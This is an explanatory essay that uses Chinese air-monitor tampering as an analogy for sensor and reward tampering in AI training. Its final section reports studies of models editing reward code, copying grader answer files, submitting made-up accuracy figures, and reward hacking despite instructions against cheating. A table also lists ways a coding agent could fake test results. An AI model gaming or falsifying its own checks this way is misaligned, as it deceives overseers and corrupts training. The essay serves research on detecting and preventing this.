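# Pollution monitor tampering as an analogy for sensor tampering in AI reward design

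## How a measurement becomes an incentive

Pollution monitor tampering occurs when people falsify the air-quality or emissions readings that a government uses to judge them. A city official whose promotion depends on cleaner air, or a factory manager who pays a fine above a certain emission level, can get a good reading by cutting pollution or by interfering with the equipment that measures it. AI developers face a similar problem. They train many systems by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them towards higher scores, so a system that can affect the scoring may earn a high score without doing the task.

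Several writers have noticed the resemblance in passing. Anthropic's summary of its own research, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), opens with teachers who teach to the test. The essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, likens AI models that perform for their evaluators to Volkswagen, whose software recognised emissions tests and altered the car's performance until the test ended. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulations have the same structure as the rules that score AI systems, since both set measurable outcomes and thresholds and leave the purpose partly unstated. Its experiments concern legal loopholes, though, not falsified measurements. No published text seems to compare monitor tampering with its AI counterpart at length, so the comparison here draws on both environmental economics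 and AI safety research.

### One reading, from the air to the appraisal

To measure PM10, the concentration of airborne particles 10 micrometres or less in diameter, a monitoring station draws in air through an intake that keeps out coarser dust. An instrument measures the mass of the remaining particles. A computer converts its signal into micrograms per cubic metre, averages the result over an hour or a day, and sends it to a government database, where it is used as evidence about somebody's performance.

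The agent is whoever is judged by a measurement and can act on the world. The overseer is whoever sets the incentive and relies on the reading. The measured quantity is what the overseer cares about, which here is the pollution that residents breathe. The reading is only the number that the measuring process reports.

Air pollution monitoring in China is a well-documented example of a measurement becoming an incentive. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) explains that the central government sets targets for local officials and ties their promotion to meeting them. When cleaner air became an important target, local governments were responsible for both meeting it and collecting the data. Local environmental bureaus sent their figures to the central authority without validation, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower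 number. China's environment ministry complained that local governments "act as both the player and the referee", according to Radio Free Asia's *China Holds Five Officials Over 'Falsification' of Air Monitoring Data*.

Over the next few years, in waves that ended in late 2014, the government automated the last steps of the process. Stations began sending their readings to the central government in real time, and public websites began showing hourly figures from more than 1,600 of them. New rules also require 20 hours of data for a daily PM10 average instead of 12, and 27 days for a monthly average instead of 5, which makes it much harder to leave out a bad week. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, yet as soon as a city's stations went automatic, reported PM10 rose by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, against a later mean of 99.5. Much of the missing pollution had evidently been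 lost between the instrument and the database.

The chain from measurement to penalty is shorter for a factory. A monitor measures what the plant emits, and the regulator penalizes the plant if the reading exceeds a legal limit. Radio Free Asia reported that inspectors in Hebei province found that a coking plant, which bakes coal into fuel for steelmaking, had tampered with its emissions monitor to avoid sanctions. Tampering can also happen at the sensor itself. Staff at a monitoring station in the city of Xi'an allegedly stuffed the sensors with cotton.

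### One reward, from the task to the training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

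The loop from measurement to incentive can be very short for a language model, an AI system that writes text. In training run by Liu and colleagues, the model wrote a group of candidate answers to each prompt, and a simulator scored them. The training program subtracted the group's average from each answer's reward, then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The task affected these calculations only through the simulator's score.

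*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls the system that produces an agent's reward the reward process. Sensors collect information about the world, and a reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, turns that information into a number. When nobody can write such a program, developers may train a second model on users' feedback to supply the reward.

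Suppose a developer wants an AI system to write a function that works on every possible input. Checking every input is out of the question, so the developer runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, use this as an example of feedback from indirect measurement. Another of their examples is a website that records how long users stay because it has no way to observe whether they are satisfied. The tests play the part of the air monitor:

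| Link in the chain | City air | AI coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Pollution that residents breathe | Whether the program works |
| Sensor | Intake and instrument | Tests |
| Reading | PM10 figure in the database | Passes and failures |
| Rule | Promotion target or schedule of fines | Reward function |
| Reward | Promotion, or no fine | A number, such as 1 or 0 |
| Effect on conduct | The official plans around the target | Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely |

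The parallel is weakest in the last row. An official reads the rule, foresees the appraisal and decides what to do, subject to conscience and criminal law. A policy in training need not understand anything about its reward or the sensor, because training strengthens behaviour that happens to precede a high score. An AI system could therefore learn to tamper by accident, which is unlikely for an official.

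*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the possibility that a system that never had the chance to tamper during training might later reason about where its past rewards came from and act on its conclusion. It would then be more like the official, who also works out the advantage of tampering with a pollution monitor before trying it.

### What the reading depends on

A little notation makes the common structure plain. Let S stand for the state of the world, including the measured quantity. Let θ (theta) stand for the condition of the measuring process: whether the intake is clear and the data complete, say, or whether the test files still contain the tests that the developer wrote. The reading O depends on both, and the reward depends on the reading:

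O = O(S; θ), reward = R(O).

Everitt and colleagues use nearly the same symbols in their 2021 paper. They allow θ to vary within an intended range, because turning a camera changes what it records without anyone having cheated. It is harder to say exactly where that range ends, especially in pollution cases.

In a hypothetical example, an official receives a bonus of 1 if the PM10 reading is 100 or lower and 0 otherwise. The true PM10 level is 150. When the monitor is in its proper condition, θ₀, the reading is O(150; θ₀) = 150 and the bonus is 0. The official can close some furnaces and bring the level down to 100, so that O(100; θ₀) = 100 and the bonus is 1. The official can also block the intake so that a third of the particles never reach the instrument, which puts the monitor in condition θ₁. Then O(150; θ₁) = 100, and the bonus is again 1.

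The observed reward, R(O(S; θ)), is the reward the agent gets. The true reward is what the agent would get from an accurate measurement. If the monitor is accurate when nobody has touched it, the true reward is R(O(S; θ₀)). In the honest case, both rewards equal 1. When the intake is blocked, the observed reward is still 1, but the true reward is 0.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a corruption function that, for each state of the world, takes the true reward as input and returns the observed reward. In most states the two are the same. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the function returns the maximum reward there, whatever the true reward is.

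A gap can also open while θ stays as the designer left it. The same 2017 paper describes an AI system in a boat-racing game that learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. The game counted the targets correctly, but its designers cared about racing.

### Why the agent has a reason to change θ

In the numerical example, R depends only on O, so two ways of reaching the same O earn the same reward, and the agent's choice depends on how difficult or expensive each one is. Closing furnaces is expensive, while putting cotton in the monitor costs little, at least until someone catches the official. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* states that the corresponding danger for AI arises if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal.

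Everitt and colleagues (2021) give a more formal version. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event, meaning a goal it pursues only as a means, if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. One causal route from action to reward runs through the state of the world and then the reading. Another runs through θ and then the reading. The overseer wants the agent to use only the first route, but an agent that maximises observed reward has no such preference.

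Their worked example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. A tile elsewhere on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real ones.

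Standard reinforcement learning leaves out this second route because, as Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab*, it assumes the agent cannot interfere with the channel that delivers its reward. That assumption is reasonable for most video games, but it fails when the agent, the sensor and the computer that calculates the reward share an environment and can affect one another. An air monitor has the same weakness, since it usually stands in the city whose officials are judged partly by its readings.

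An agent that steers by the same observations that determine its reward may have a reason not to fake them, because it would lose information it needs to act. According to the 2021 paper, this restraint disappears when the reward function has its own sensor. Officials are mostly in that second position, because a mayor can run a city without an accurate PM10 figure. A coding system is somewhere in between, because it needs accurate test results only while it is trying to find its bugs.

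A reason to tamper does not always lead to tampering, and Chinese cities clearly varied in their response to a national incentive. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the jump in reported pollution when monitoring was automated in each of 74 cities, and found statistically significant underreporting in 33. Some of the other 41 may also have underreported, since the test could miss a small distortion. Underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. This roughly fits the comparison of costs, since a dirtier city has to cut pollution more to meet a target honestly.

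### Terms for the shortcuts and the safeguards

Sensor tampering changes θ, so that the reading stops tracking the measured quantity. Reward function tampering instead changes R, the rule or program that turns readings into reward, as an official would by rewriting the promotion formula. Gaming changes neither θ nor R, but finds an unintended way to get a high reward, as the boat did.

Once people know which measure they will be judged by, they try to improve the measure itself, and it becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to represent. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy.

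Reward hacking is the umbrella term in AI for getting high reward without doing the intended task. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering ability in AI systems, uses it for altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers, or exploiting gaps between a task and its checks. Terms for specific kinds of reward hacking are less settled. Roger and colleagues say "measurement tampering" where others say sensor tampering, and both they and the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues class it as a kind of gaming. Separating tampering from gaming is more useful for comparing remedies, because a better target can stop the boat from circling but does nothing about cotton in a monitor's intake.

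The line between sensor and rule is also harder to draw in software. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) associates measurement tampering mainly with AI systems that act in the physical world, and reward tampering with systems such as coding assistants. In a coding task, however, the test and the program that awards the points may be two files in the same folder. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of examples for training and testing detectors, counts it as reward tampering when a checking function is replaced with one that always passes, though this could as easily be called tampering with a sensor.

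Four more terms concern safeguards. An independent measurement is a second measurement that the agent cannot corrupt by the same act that corrupts the first. For example, in 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically higher than the official figures. A held-out sensor is a measurement that the overseer never uses for reward and keeps only to check the others, such as a set of tests not used in training. Decoupled feedback is training feedback about an action other than the one the agent has just taken, so that an action cannot corrupt its own evaluation. A detector is a test, whether a statistical formula or a trained model, that flags readings that were probably tampered with. In China's automated network, a simple detector alerts the central government when neighbouring stations report inconsistent figures, and the government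 can then investigate.

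## Tampering with a sensor versus changing what it measures

### Cotton in the samplers

In February 2016 officials in Chang'an, a district of the north-western Chinese city of Xi'an, moved the district's air-monitoring station to the roof of a university building. The station belonged to the national network and sent hourly readings to the national monitoring centre, which published them live. A private company maintained the equipment under a contract with the environment ministry. Local officials could not enter without permission, but Li Sen, who ran air monitoring for the district, used the move to get round this rule. According to a summary of the later judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, Li kept the station's key and memorised the password to its monitors. Police sources said he had copied the key, according to Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station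 Accused of Tampering With Sensors*.

Li then began stuffing cotton into the samplers, the devices that draw in air for the instruments. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports 28 acts of tampering by four government employees in February and early March. Li was responsible for 12 of them between 5 February and 6 March, and three subordinates for another 12 on Li's instructions. Caixin did not itemise the rest. Cotton in a sampler catches particles on their way in, much as a face mask does. The reporter 宁 (2017) made that comparison in *作案手法全国首例* when covering the trial. It was almost literal, since investigators found ten cotton masks in Li's office, five of them cut into pieces.

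The motive was Xi'an's ranking of its districts on how well they were dealing with smog. Officials in a low-ranked district could expect to be held accountable, and Li told the court that Chang'an had already been criticized for its ranking. By his account, He Limin, the director of the district's environmental bureau, had ordered staff "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". Li had sent the director a photograph of a sampler and explained how to tamper with it, and the director tacitly agreed.

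The cotton's effect showed in the data. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41%, from 361 to 213, while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14%, from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, while the others fell slightly, from 318 to 310. Putting cotton in and taking it out again could well have caused these swings. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026), a study of how Chinese cities influence the firms that run their monitors, mentions that officials in Xi'an sometimes removed the blockage when readings became "too low" and put it back when pollution rose.

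Similar tampering took place in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an. On the afternoon of 22 February, Zhang Feng, who was in charge of the stations there, drove to a site, carried two samplers out of view of the security cameras, and stuffed them with cotton balls three centimetres wide. At 1 p.m. two days later, the site reported about 15 micrograms per cubic metre of PM2.5, particles 2.5 micrometres or less across. Readings at other sites in the district were more than four times higher.

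The national centre noticed Chang'an's low figures during a routine check on 5 March. When the maintenance company tested the airflow through the instrument, it found cotton in the inlet. On 7 and 9 March two of Li's subordinates went back to the station to delete the surveillance footage. Meanwhile the false readings had gone into the air-quality ranking of 74 cities that the ministry reported to China's cabinet.

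In June 2017 the Xi'an Intermediate People's Court sentenced Li to 22 months in prison, He Limin to 19, and the other three Chang'an defendants to 15 or 16. In the Yanliang case Zhang Feng received 19 months and Tang Shixing, the chief of the district's environmental bureau, received 17. The Chang'an defendants were convicted of disrupting a computer information system, although they had tampered with the monitor using cotton, and lawyers have argued about the charge since.

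### From the database back to the furnace

Blocking a monitor with cotton is one way to lower its reading without cleaning the city's air. The methods differ in where they interfere in the chain from the city's chimneys to the government database.

An official can change a reading after the instrument has recorded it. Cui Sheng, an environmental activist, told Radio Free Asia that local officials used to meddle with results by computer, and turned to physical methods after the central government took back control of some stations. Blocking the intake interferes before the instrument takes its measurement, so the computer stores an accurate reading of filtered air.

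Spraying water interferes with a reading from outside the station. The best-known tool for this is the mist cannon, a large blower, usually mounted on a truck, that sprays fine droplets to clear dust and smoke from the air. *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data* (Zheng, 2018) notes that many cities, including Beijing, use mist cannons to clean the air over small areas. Officials in Xinyu, in Jiangxi province, had used them around a monitoring station the previous September and October. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports a similar case at a lakeside tourist site in Henan province. The ministry did not say how far the mist had moved the readings in either place. Cui said that the monitoring station next to him had water sprinklers all around it to influence its figures. In all these cases the instrument works properly and accurately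 measures the damp, clean air around it.

Cities can also clean the air for real, but only near the monitors. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for this using satellite estimates of PM2.5, which cover places without stations. Chinese cities automated their stations in three waves, so they could compare air near the monitors with air further away, before and after each wave. Before automation, the two followed similar trends. Afterwards, the air within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2% cleaner than the air in unmonitored areas. The change in pollution across whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero.

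The team's policy bulletin, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), explains how cities did it. The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that mention specific measures near the monitors, such as limits on coal burning, dust suppression and traffic restrictions. Heat-detecting satellites were 10.1% less likely to pick up industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a monitor than in unmonitored areas. Humidity near monitors also rose, as one would expect if some of the dust suppression used water. Li's subordinates had deleted video to hide what they did, but these cities put their plans in government documents, so they presumably thought the measures were acceptable.

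The last option is to cut emissions across the city by closing furnaces or fitting filters, so the reading falls because the air is cleaner everywhere.

Blocking one way of gaming a monitor tends to push people towards another. According to the bulletin, the gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system. The bulletin also states that automation left local governments with "virtually no ability to manipulate data directly". That is probably right about the figures in the database, but it is too strong as a general claim, because officials in Xi'an were stuffing samplers more than a year after the last wave of automation.

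A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and runs programs, has a similar set of options when a developer scores its work with tests:

| Response | Pollution official | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stored result | Edit the figure in the database | Edit the log so that failures appear as passes |
| Interfere with the sensor | Put cotton in the intake | Replace the tests with ones that always pass |
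| Change only what the sensor meets | Spray mist at the station | Make the program recognise a test run and return the expected answers |
| Improve things only near the sensor | Clean up within 3 kilometres | Fix only the cases that the tests cover |
| Improve the thing itself | Cut emissions citywide | Write a program that works on every input |

Volkswagen's cars, with their test-recognising software, belong in the middle row.

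### How much of the change is real

One way to compare these responses is to divide the change in the measured quantity by the change in the reading. The result is the share of the reported improvement that actually happened:

ratio = (true level before − true level after) ÷ (reading before − reading after).

In the following made-up example, a city's air starts at 75 micrograms per cubic metre and its monitor reads the same. The figure for cotton is close to what happened in Yanliang, and the other figures are illustrations.

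| Response | New reading | New city level | True change ÷ change in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton in the intake | 15 | 75 | 0 ÷ 60 = 0 |
| Spraying at the station | 50 | 74 | 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04 |
| Cleaning near the monitor | 65 | 73 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Cutting emissions citywide | 60 | 60 | 15 ÷ 15 = 1 |

The overseer sees only the readings. Blocking the monitor with cotton improves them most, followed by spraying water near it. Cutting emissions improves them considerably less, though it is the only response that does residents much good.

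Real data have shown a ratio close to 0. In 2016 the ministry put private firms in charge of running nearly all national stations, and some cities then gave other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. Fisman and colleagues found that after such a contract, reported pollution fell by between 3.3% and 5%, depending on the pollution measure, while satellite estimates for the 10 kilometres around each station showed no significant change. Satellite estimates are less precise than ground readings, so they may have missed a small real improvement, but the ground readings fell much more clearly than the satellite estimates did.

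The results for the country as a whole are better. Peng (2020), in *Selective siting or strategic cleaning*, estimated that cleaning near monitors could account for 5% of the observed fall in PM2.5 in China from 2011 to 2017. If nothing else distorted the readings over that period, the national ratio would be about 0.95. Peng also found no evidence that officials had placed stations in clean spots to begin with, largely because the central authorities chose most of the sites.

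Calculating the ratio properly requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose the wind lowers the city's level from 75 to 70 in the week that someone inserts cotton that stops 80% of particles. The reading drops to 14. Comparing before with after gives 5 ÷ 61, or about 0.08, which wrongly credits the cotton with the wind's effect. The right comparison is with the same windy week without the cotton, when both the city's level and the reading would have been 70. Compared with that, the cotton lowered the reading by 56 and the city's level by 0, so the ratio is 0. This is why Yang and colleagues compared areas near and far from monitors over time. A before-and-after figure would have mixed the effect of automation with every other reason Chinese air changed in those years.

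The ratio also leaves out how the agent changed the reading. Suppose a program gives the right answer for half of its one million possible inputs, and a developer tests it on 20 of them, of which it passes 10. A coding agent then adds ten special cases, one for each failing test. The pass rate rises from 50% to 100%, while the share of all inputs that the program handles correctly rises by 0.001 of a percentage point. The ratio is 0.00002, far below the figure for spraying, even though the agent did not change the tests, the log or the reward function. A ratio near 0 means that the reading has become nearly worthless as evidence of improvement, but deciding whether anyone tampered with the sensor requires a definition of tampering.

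### The picture in front of the camera

Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the relationship between what the reward function observes and the features of the world that matter for the task. The designer allows for some variation in this relationship, such as a camera turning, and an agent tampers when it changes the relationship beyond the intended range. Their paper calls this RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function), which is the same as sensor tampering. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

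Suppose an experimenter could set the city's pollution to any level and then read the monitor. With a clean intake, pollution levels of 75 and 150 give readings of 75 and 150. If cotton stops 80% of the particles, the same levels give 15 and 30. If mist removes a third of the particles around the station, they give 50 and 100. Cutting emissions doesn't change how the readings depend on the city's pollution. If closing furnaces lowers pollution from 75 to 60, a monitor with a clean intake reads 60, as it would have at that level before the closures.

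It matters that the definition concerns the features relevant to the task rather than the full state of the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera. The camera works as before, in the sense that it still shows whatever is in front of it, and anyone who looked only at the camera would find nothing wrong. But the designer wanted to know about the room behind the picture, and the image no longer depends on the room.

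Spraying mist around the intake works in the same way. The instrument correctly weighs the particles it draws in, and the air there really does contain fewer of them than it did an hour earlier. But the overseer wants to know about the air that a city's residents breathe, and the mist has changed how the reading depends on that air, so spraying counts as sensor tampering even though the equipment works properly. It would not be tampering if the overseer wanted to know only about the air within a few metres of the intake. In the earlier notation, θ must therefore include the air immediately around the intake, or whatever stands between the camera and the room, as well as the machine itself.

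Rain also washes particles out of the air at the intake, but it falls on the rest of the city too, so the reading still tracks what people breathe. Any designer of an outdoor monitor would have expected rain. A truck that sprayed the whole city evenly would be similar to rain, but the truck in Xinyu was at the station.

### Changing the rule, or leaving everything alone

Sensor tampering gives the overseer a false reading. In reward function tampering, the reading may be accurate, but the agent interferes with how it is converted into reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the program that calculates the reward initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past the square where the user stands, the user corrects the program. Stepping on one of two other squares flips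 the value of a rock between −1 and +1, and stepping on the other does the same for a diamond.

An agent that maximises its reward sets both switches to +1 and pushes rocks as well as diamonds into the goal area. The program still counts every object correctly, but the agent has changed the rewards assigned to them. It also has a reason to avoid the user, who would restore the intended rewards. The paper classes both changing the switches and avoiding the user as reward function tampering, because the designer assumed that the agent would do neither.

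The equivalent for an official with a PM10 limit of 100 would be to get into the ministry's files and change the limit to 200. A truthful reading of 150 then earns the bonus. The ratio of true to reported change can't detect this, because the tampering doesn't affect the reading. An official who argues openly for a looser limit may get the same limit and bonus, but most people would call that politics rather than tampering, because the ministry expects officials to argue and makes the final decision itself.

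The two kinds of tampering differ in how easily an overseer can check for them. A reward function is a program that takes a definite input, so a developer who suspects tampering can feed it known readings and check the output. The link between the world and the reading is harder to test because its input is a whole state of the world. A regulator can test a pollution monitor with a known sample, but cannot supply a city whose pollution levels are already known.

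Gaming changes neither the rule nor the link between the air and the reading. Some American monitors, for example, run only every sixth day, and Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. Each reading was accurate for its day, but cities could exploit the schedule without touching the equipment.

Cleaning only near the monitors is harder to classify, but gaming seems a better label than tampering. Measures such as limiting traffic around a station are ordinary pollution controls that remove real emissions. People who live nearby breathe cleaner air, and the intake samples the neighbourhood as its designers intended. The overseer used a few places to represent the whole city, and officials put their effort into those places. Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering could still cover this if the measured quantity is the city's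 average pollution, because limiting traffic around the station changes how the reading relates to that average, just as mist does.

The remedy depends on whether someone tampered with the sensor or changed what it measures. Tighter control over the station's key and password would have made tampering harder for Li Sen, but it would do nothing about a traffic ban two streets away. For that, the overseer needs measurements from more places, or from places the city cannot predict. A developer whose coding agent fixes only the tested cases has the same problem, and protecting the test files will not help.

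### Does the line depend on what the designer wanted?

This definition depends on the words "intended range", and one could fairly object that intention is a poor basis for a definition. Two people could watch the same truck spray the same street and disagree about whether it was tampering because they had different ideas of what the monitor was for. Everitt and colleagues accept part of this objection for reward function tampering. They write that nobody can identify it from a description of states, actions and rewards alone, and that somebody must also specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions the designer meant it to operate.

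Chinese lawyers have had a version of this argument over the Xi'an case. The criminal code punishes interference that leaves a computer information system unable to operate normally. The defendants never touched the computer's software, which went on processing figures and sending them out every hour. *Criminal Law Qualitative Analysis of Interference Sampling Behavior in Environmental Monitoring* objects that courts in such cases ask whether the system achieves its purpose instead of whether it can run normally. The Xi'an court held that the sampler was an integral part of the monitoring system, so blocking it made the system malfunction. China's highest court later sided with this view and published the judgment as a guiding case for other courts in December 2018, as China Daily's *SPC releases guiding cases on cyber crimes* (2018) reported.

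Both sides have a point, and the dispute is close to the one about the camera. The system ran normally if "system" means the computer, but it had stopped working if the word means the whole arrangement for finding out how dirty the air is. Choosing between these descriptions depends on the system's purpose, which is uncomfortable in criminal law because people should be able to tell beforehand what they may be punished for.

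The usual solution is to write the intention down as a list of forbidden acts. In December 2016, while the Xi'an defendants were awaiting trial, China's highest court and its top prosecuting body issued an interpretation that lists altering parameters or monitoring data, interfering with sampling so as to seriously distort the data, and other acts that damage an environmental monitoring system. Putting cotton in the sampler plainly counts as interfering with sampling. Spraying arguably does too, but a traffic ban near the station does not obviously fit any item. An AI developer can draw up a similar list, for example by forbidding edits to test files. But a list covers only the acts its writers thought of, and a capable agent may find others.

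The distinction also depends on purpose less than it seems to. The overseer only needs to specify the quantity it cares about, not judge every possible truck, traffic ban and piece of cotton. If that quantity is the average air quality across the city, whether mist at the station changes the relationship between that average and the reading is a question of physics, which satellites or extra monitors can help settle. The ratio of true to reported change depends on purpose only through its numerator, the change in the chosen quantity. If someone redefined that quantity as the air quality within 50 metres of the station, the ratio for spraying would rise from 0.04 to nearly 1.

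Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering does not depend on the agent's intentions. A cleaner who absent-mindedly leaves a cloth over the intake changes the reading as much as Li Sen did, and so has tampered with it. This would be an unjust way to decide who goes to prison, but it suits AI training well, because a system that tampers by accident still has to be caught.

The limits of the intended range are somewhat vague. Suppose a city washes all its main roads at night and the station stands beside one of them. The monitor will show slightly cleaner air than the city average. Few people would call this tampering, but they might be less sure if the city washed that road twice a night. The designer probably never considered the question, so had no intention that could settle it. But such unclear cases are mild almost by definition, since a large distortion would fall outside any range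 the designer could plausibly have had in mind.

### Gaming and improvement in economics and machine learning

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same contrast in settings without sensors, such as lending, hiring and school admissions, where people also adapt to a published rule.

The basic model in machine learning comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016). An institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their recorded features. Each person can then alter those features at a cost, and does so if acceptance is worth more than the cost. The institution anticipates this and looks for a rule that will still sort people correctly after they adapt. The model assumes that these changes don't affect whether a person deserves acceptance, so the ratio for every response is 0, as it is for cotton.

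Under that assumption, the natural remedy is a stricter rule. If any city can cheaply take 25 off its reading by spraying, and the overseer wants a level of 75 or below, it can set the limit at 50. A city at 70 that sprays will still pass, and a city at 90 that sprays will now fail. But a city at 70 that does not spray will also fail, so the stricter limit makes the readings informative again only by requiring cities to cheat.

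Other work allows for responses that do some good. In economics, the classic source is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991). It showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks well, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest, and it can be better to weaken the reward. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) expresses a similar idea in machine learning terms. A student can raise a grade by studying or by cheating, and each activity raises each recorded feature at its own rate. The evaluator tries to weight the features so that studying is the better choice.

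Weighting two measures can make closing furnaces more rewarding than spraying. Suppose one unit of effort spent closing furnaces lowers both the station's reading and the city's average by 1, while one unit spent spraying lowers the reading by 5 and the average by 0.2, the same ratio of 0.04 as before. If the overseer rewards only the station's reading, spraying earns five times as much as closing furnaces. Suppose the overseer also uses an estimate of the whole city's air, perhaps from satellites, and gives a reward of w for each point off the reading and v for each point off the estimate. A unit of effort on furnaces then earns w + v, and a unit on spraying earns 5w + 0.2v. Furnaces earn more when v is more than five times w, so the overseer can keep using the station but must rely mainly on the citywide estimate, which spraying barely affects.

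Real cities seem to ease enforcement near pollution monitors once they have an easier way to lower readings. Fisman and colleagues looked at penalties for air pollution before and after a city gave a contract to the firm that ran its monitors. Penalties became less common for factories within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Factories close to stations tend to be larger and dirtier, so the city was easing off where cutting emissions would have improved its readings most. If the firm was making the readings look better for the city, as the study argues, the city no longer needed those cuts. False readings can therefore remove a reason to clean the air, as well as misinform the overseer.

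*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) made the distinction between gaming and improvement explicitly causal. A person improves by changing something that causes the outcome the institution cares about, and games the rule by changing something that is correlated with that outcome but doesn't cause it. The paper includes a proof that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement has to solve a non-trivial causal inference problem, so knowing which features predict a good outcome is not enough.

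Air pollution is a fairly easy case by this standard. Furnaces put particles into the city's air, and that air reaches the monitor, while a mist cannon at the station affects little besides the monitor. The regulator knows this before looking at any data. A developer who rewards a language model for long, well-organised answers knows less about cause and effect. Length and tidy headings may help people understand an answer, or they may merely be common in answers that were good for other reasons. Until the developer finds out which, they cannot tell whether a model that writes longer answers has improved.

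## How AI systems have interfered with their own scores

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues showed that rewarding language models for fairly mild gaming, such as flattering a user's opinions, can lead them to tamper with their own reward. The models sometimes edited the code that calculated it, which nobody had trained them to do.

That experiment used training designed to bring out the behaviour. Since 2025, researchers have mostly tested models that companies trained for general use, and these models also interfere with their scores. Some give the grader false or borrowed evidence, and others change the tests or the grading program. A few alter the stored score or try to influence the people and models that judge them.

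### The evidence the grader sees

In many tasks, an agent can look for a stored answer instead of working it out. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took this and other shortcuts in multi-step computer tasks such as searching logs or training a small predictive model. Every task had an honest solution, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman left in place weaknesses that are common in public benchmarks (sets of tasks for comparing AI systems), such as grading files that the agent can open. The share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

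In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. This was gaming rather than tampering, since the grader still correctly recognised the right answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's behavior is harder to classify. It was supposed to train a predictive model and report that model's accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the program checked only for a file with the right name and three accuracy figures, and supplied an empty file and plausible, made-up figures. It described this in its notes as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman counts this as skipping required steps and uses "tampering" for changes to the evaluation itself. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, though, it looks like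 sensor tampering, because the checker's only information about the predictive model's quality was the accuracy figures, which no longer depended on that quality. A local environmental bureau did much the same when it sent an invented PM10 figure to a database, which recorded the figure unchanged.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described several cases of its own in June 2025. In one, according to Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, a model retrieved the correct answer from the scoring program, which had already calculated it. METR also tried asking a model not to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

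| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |

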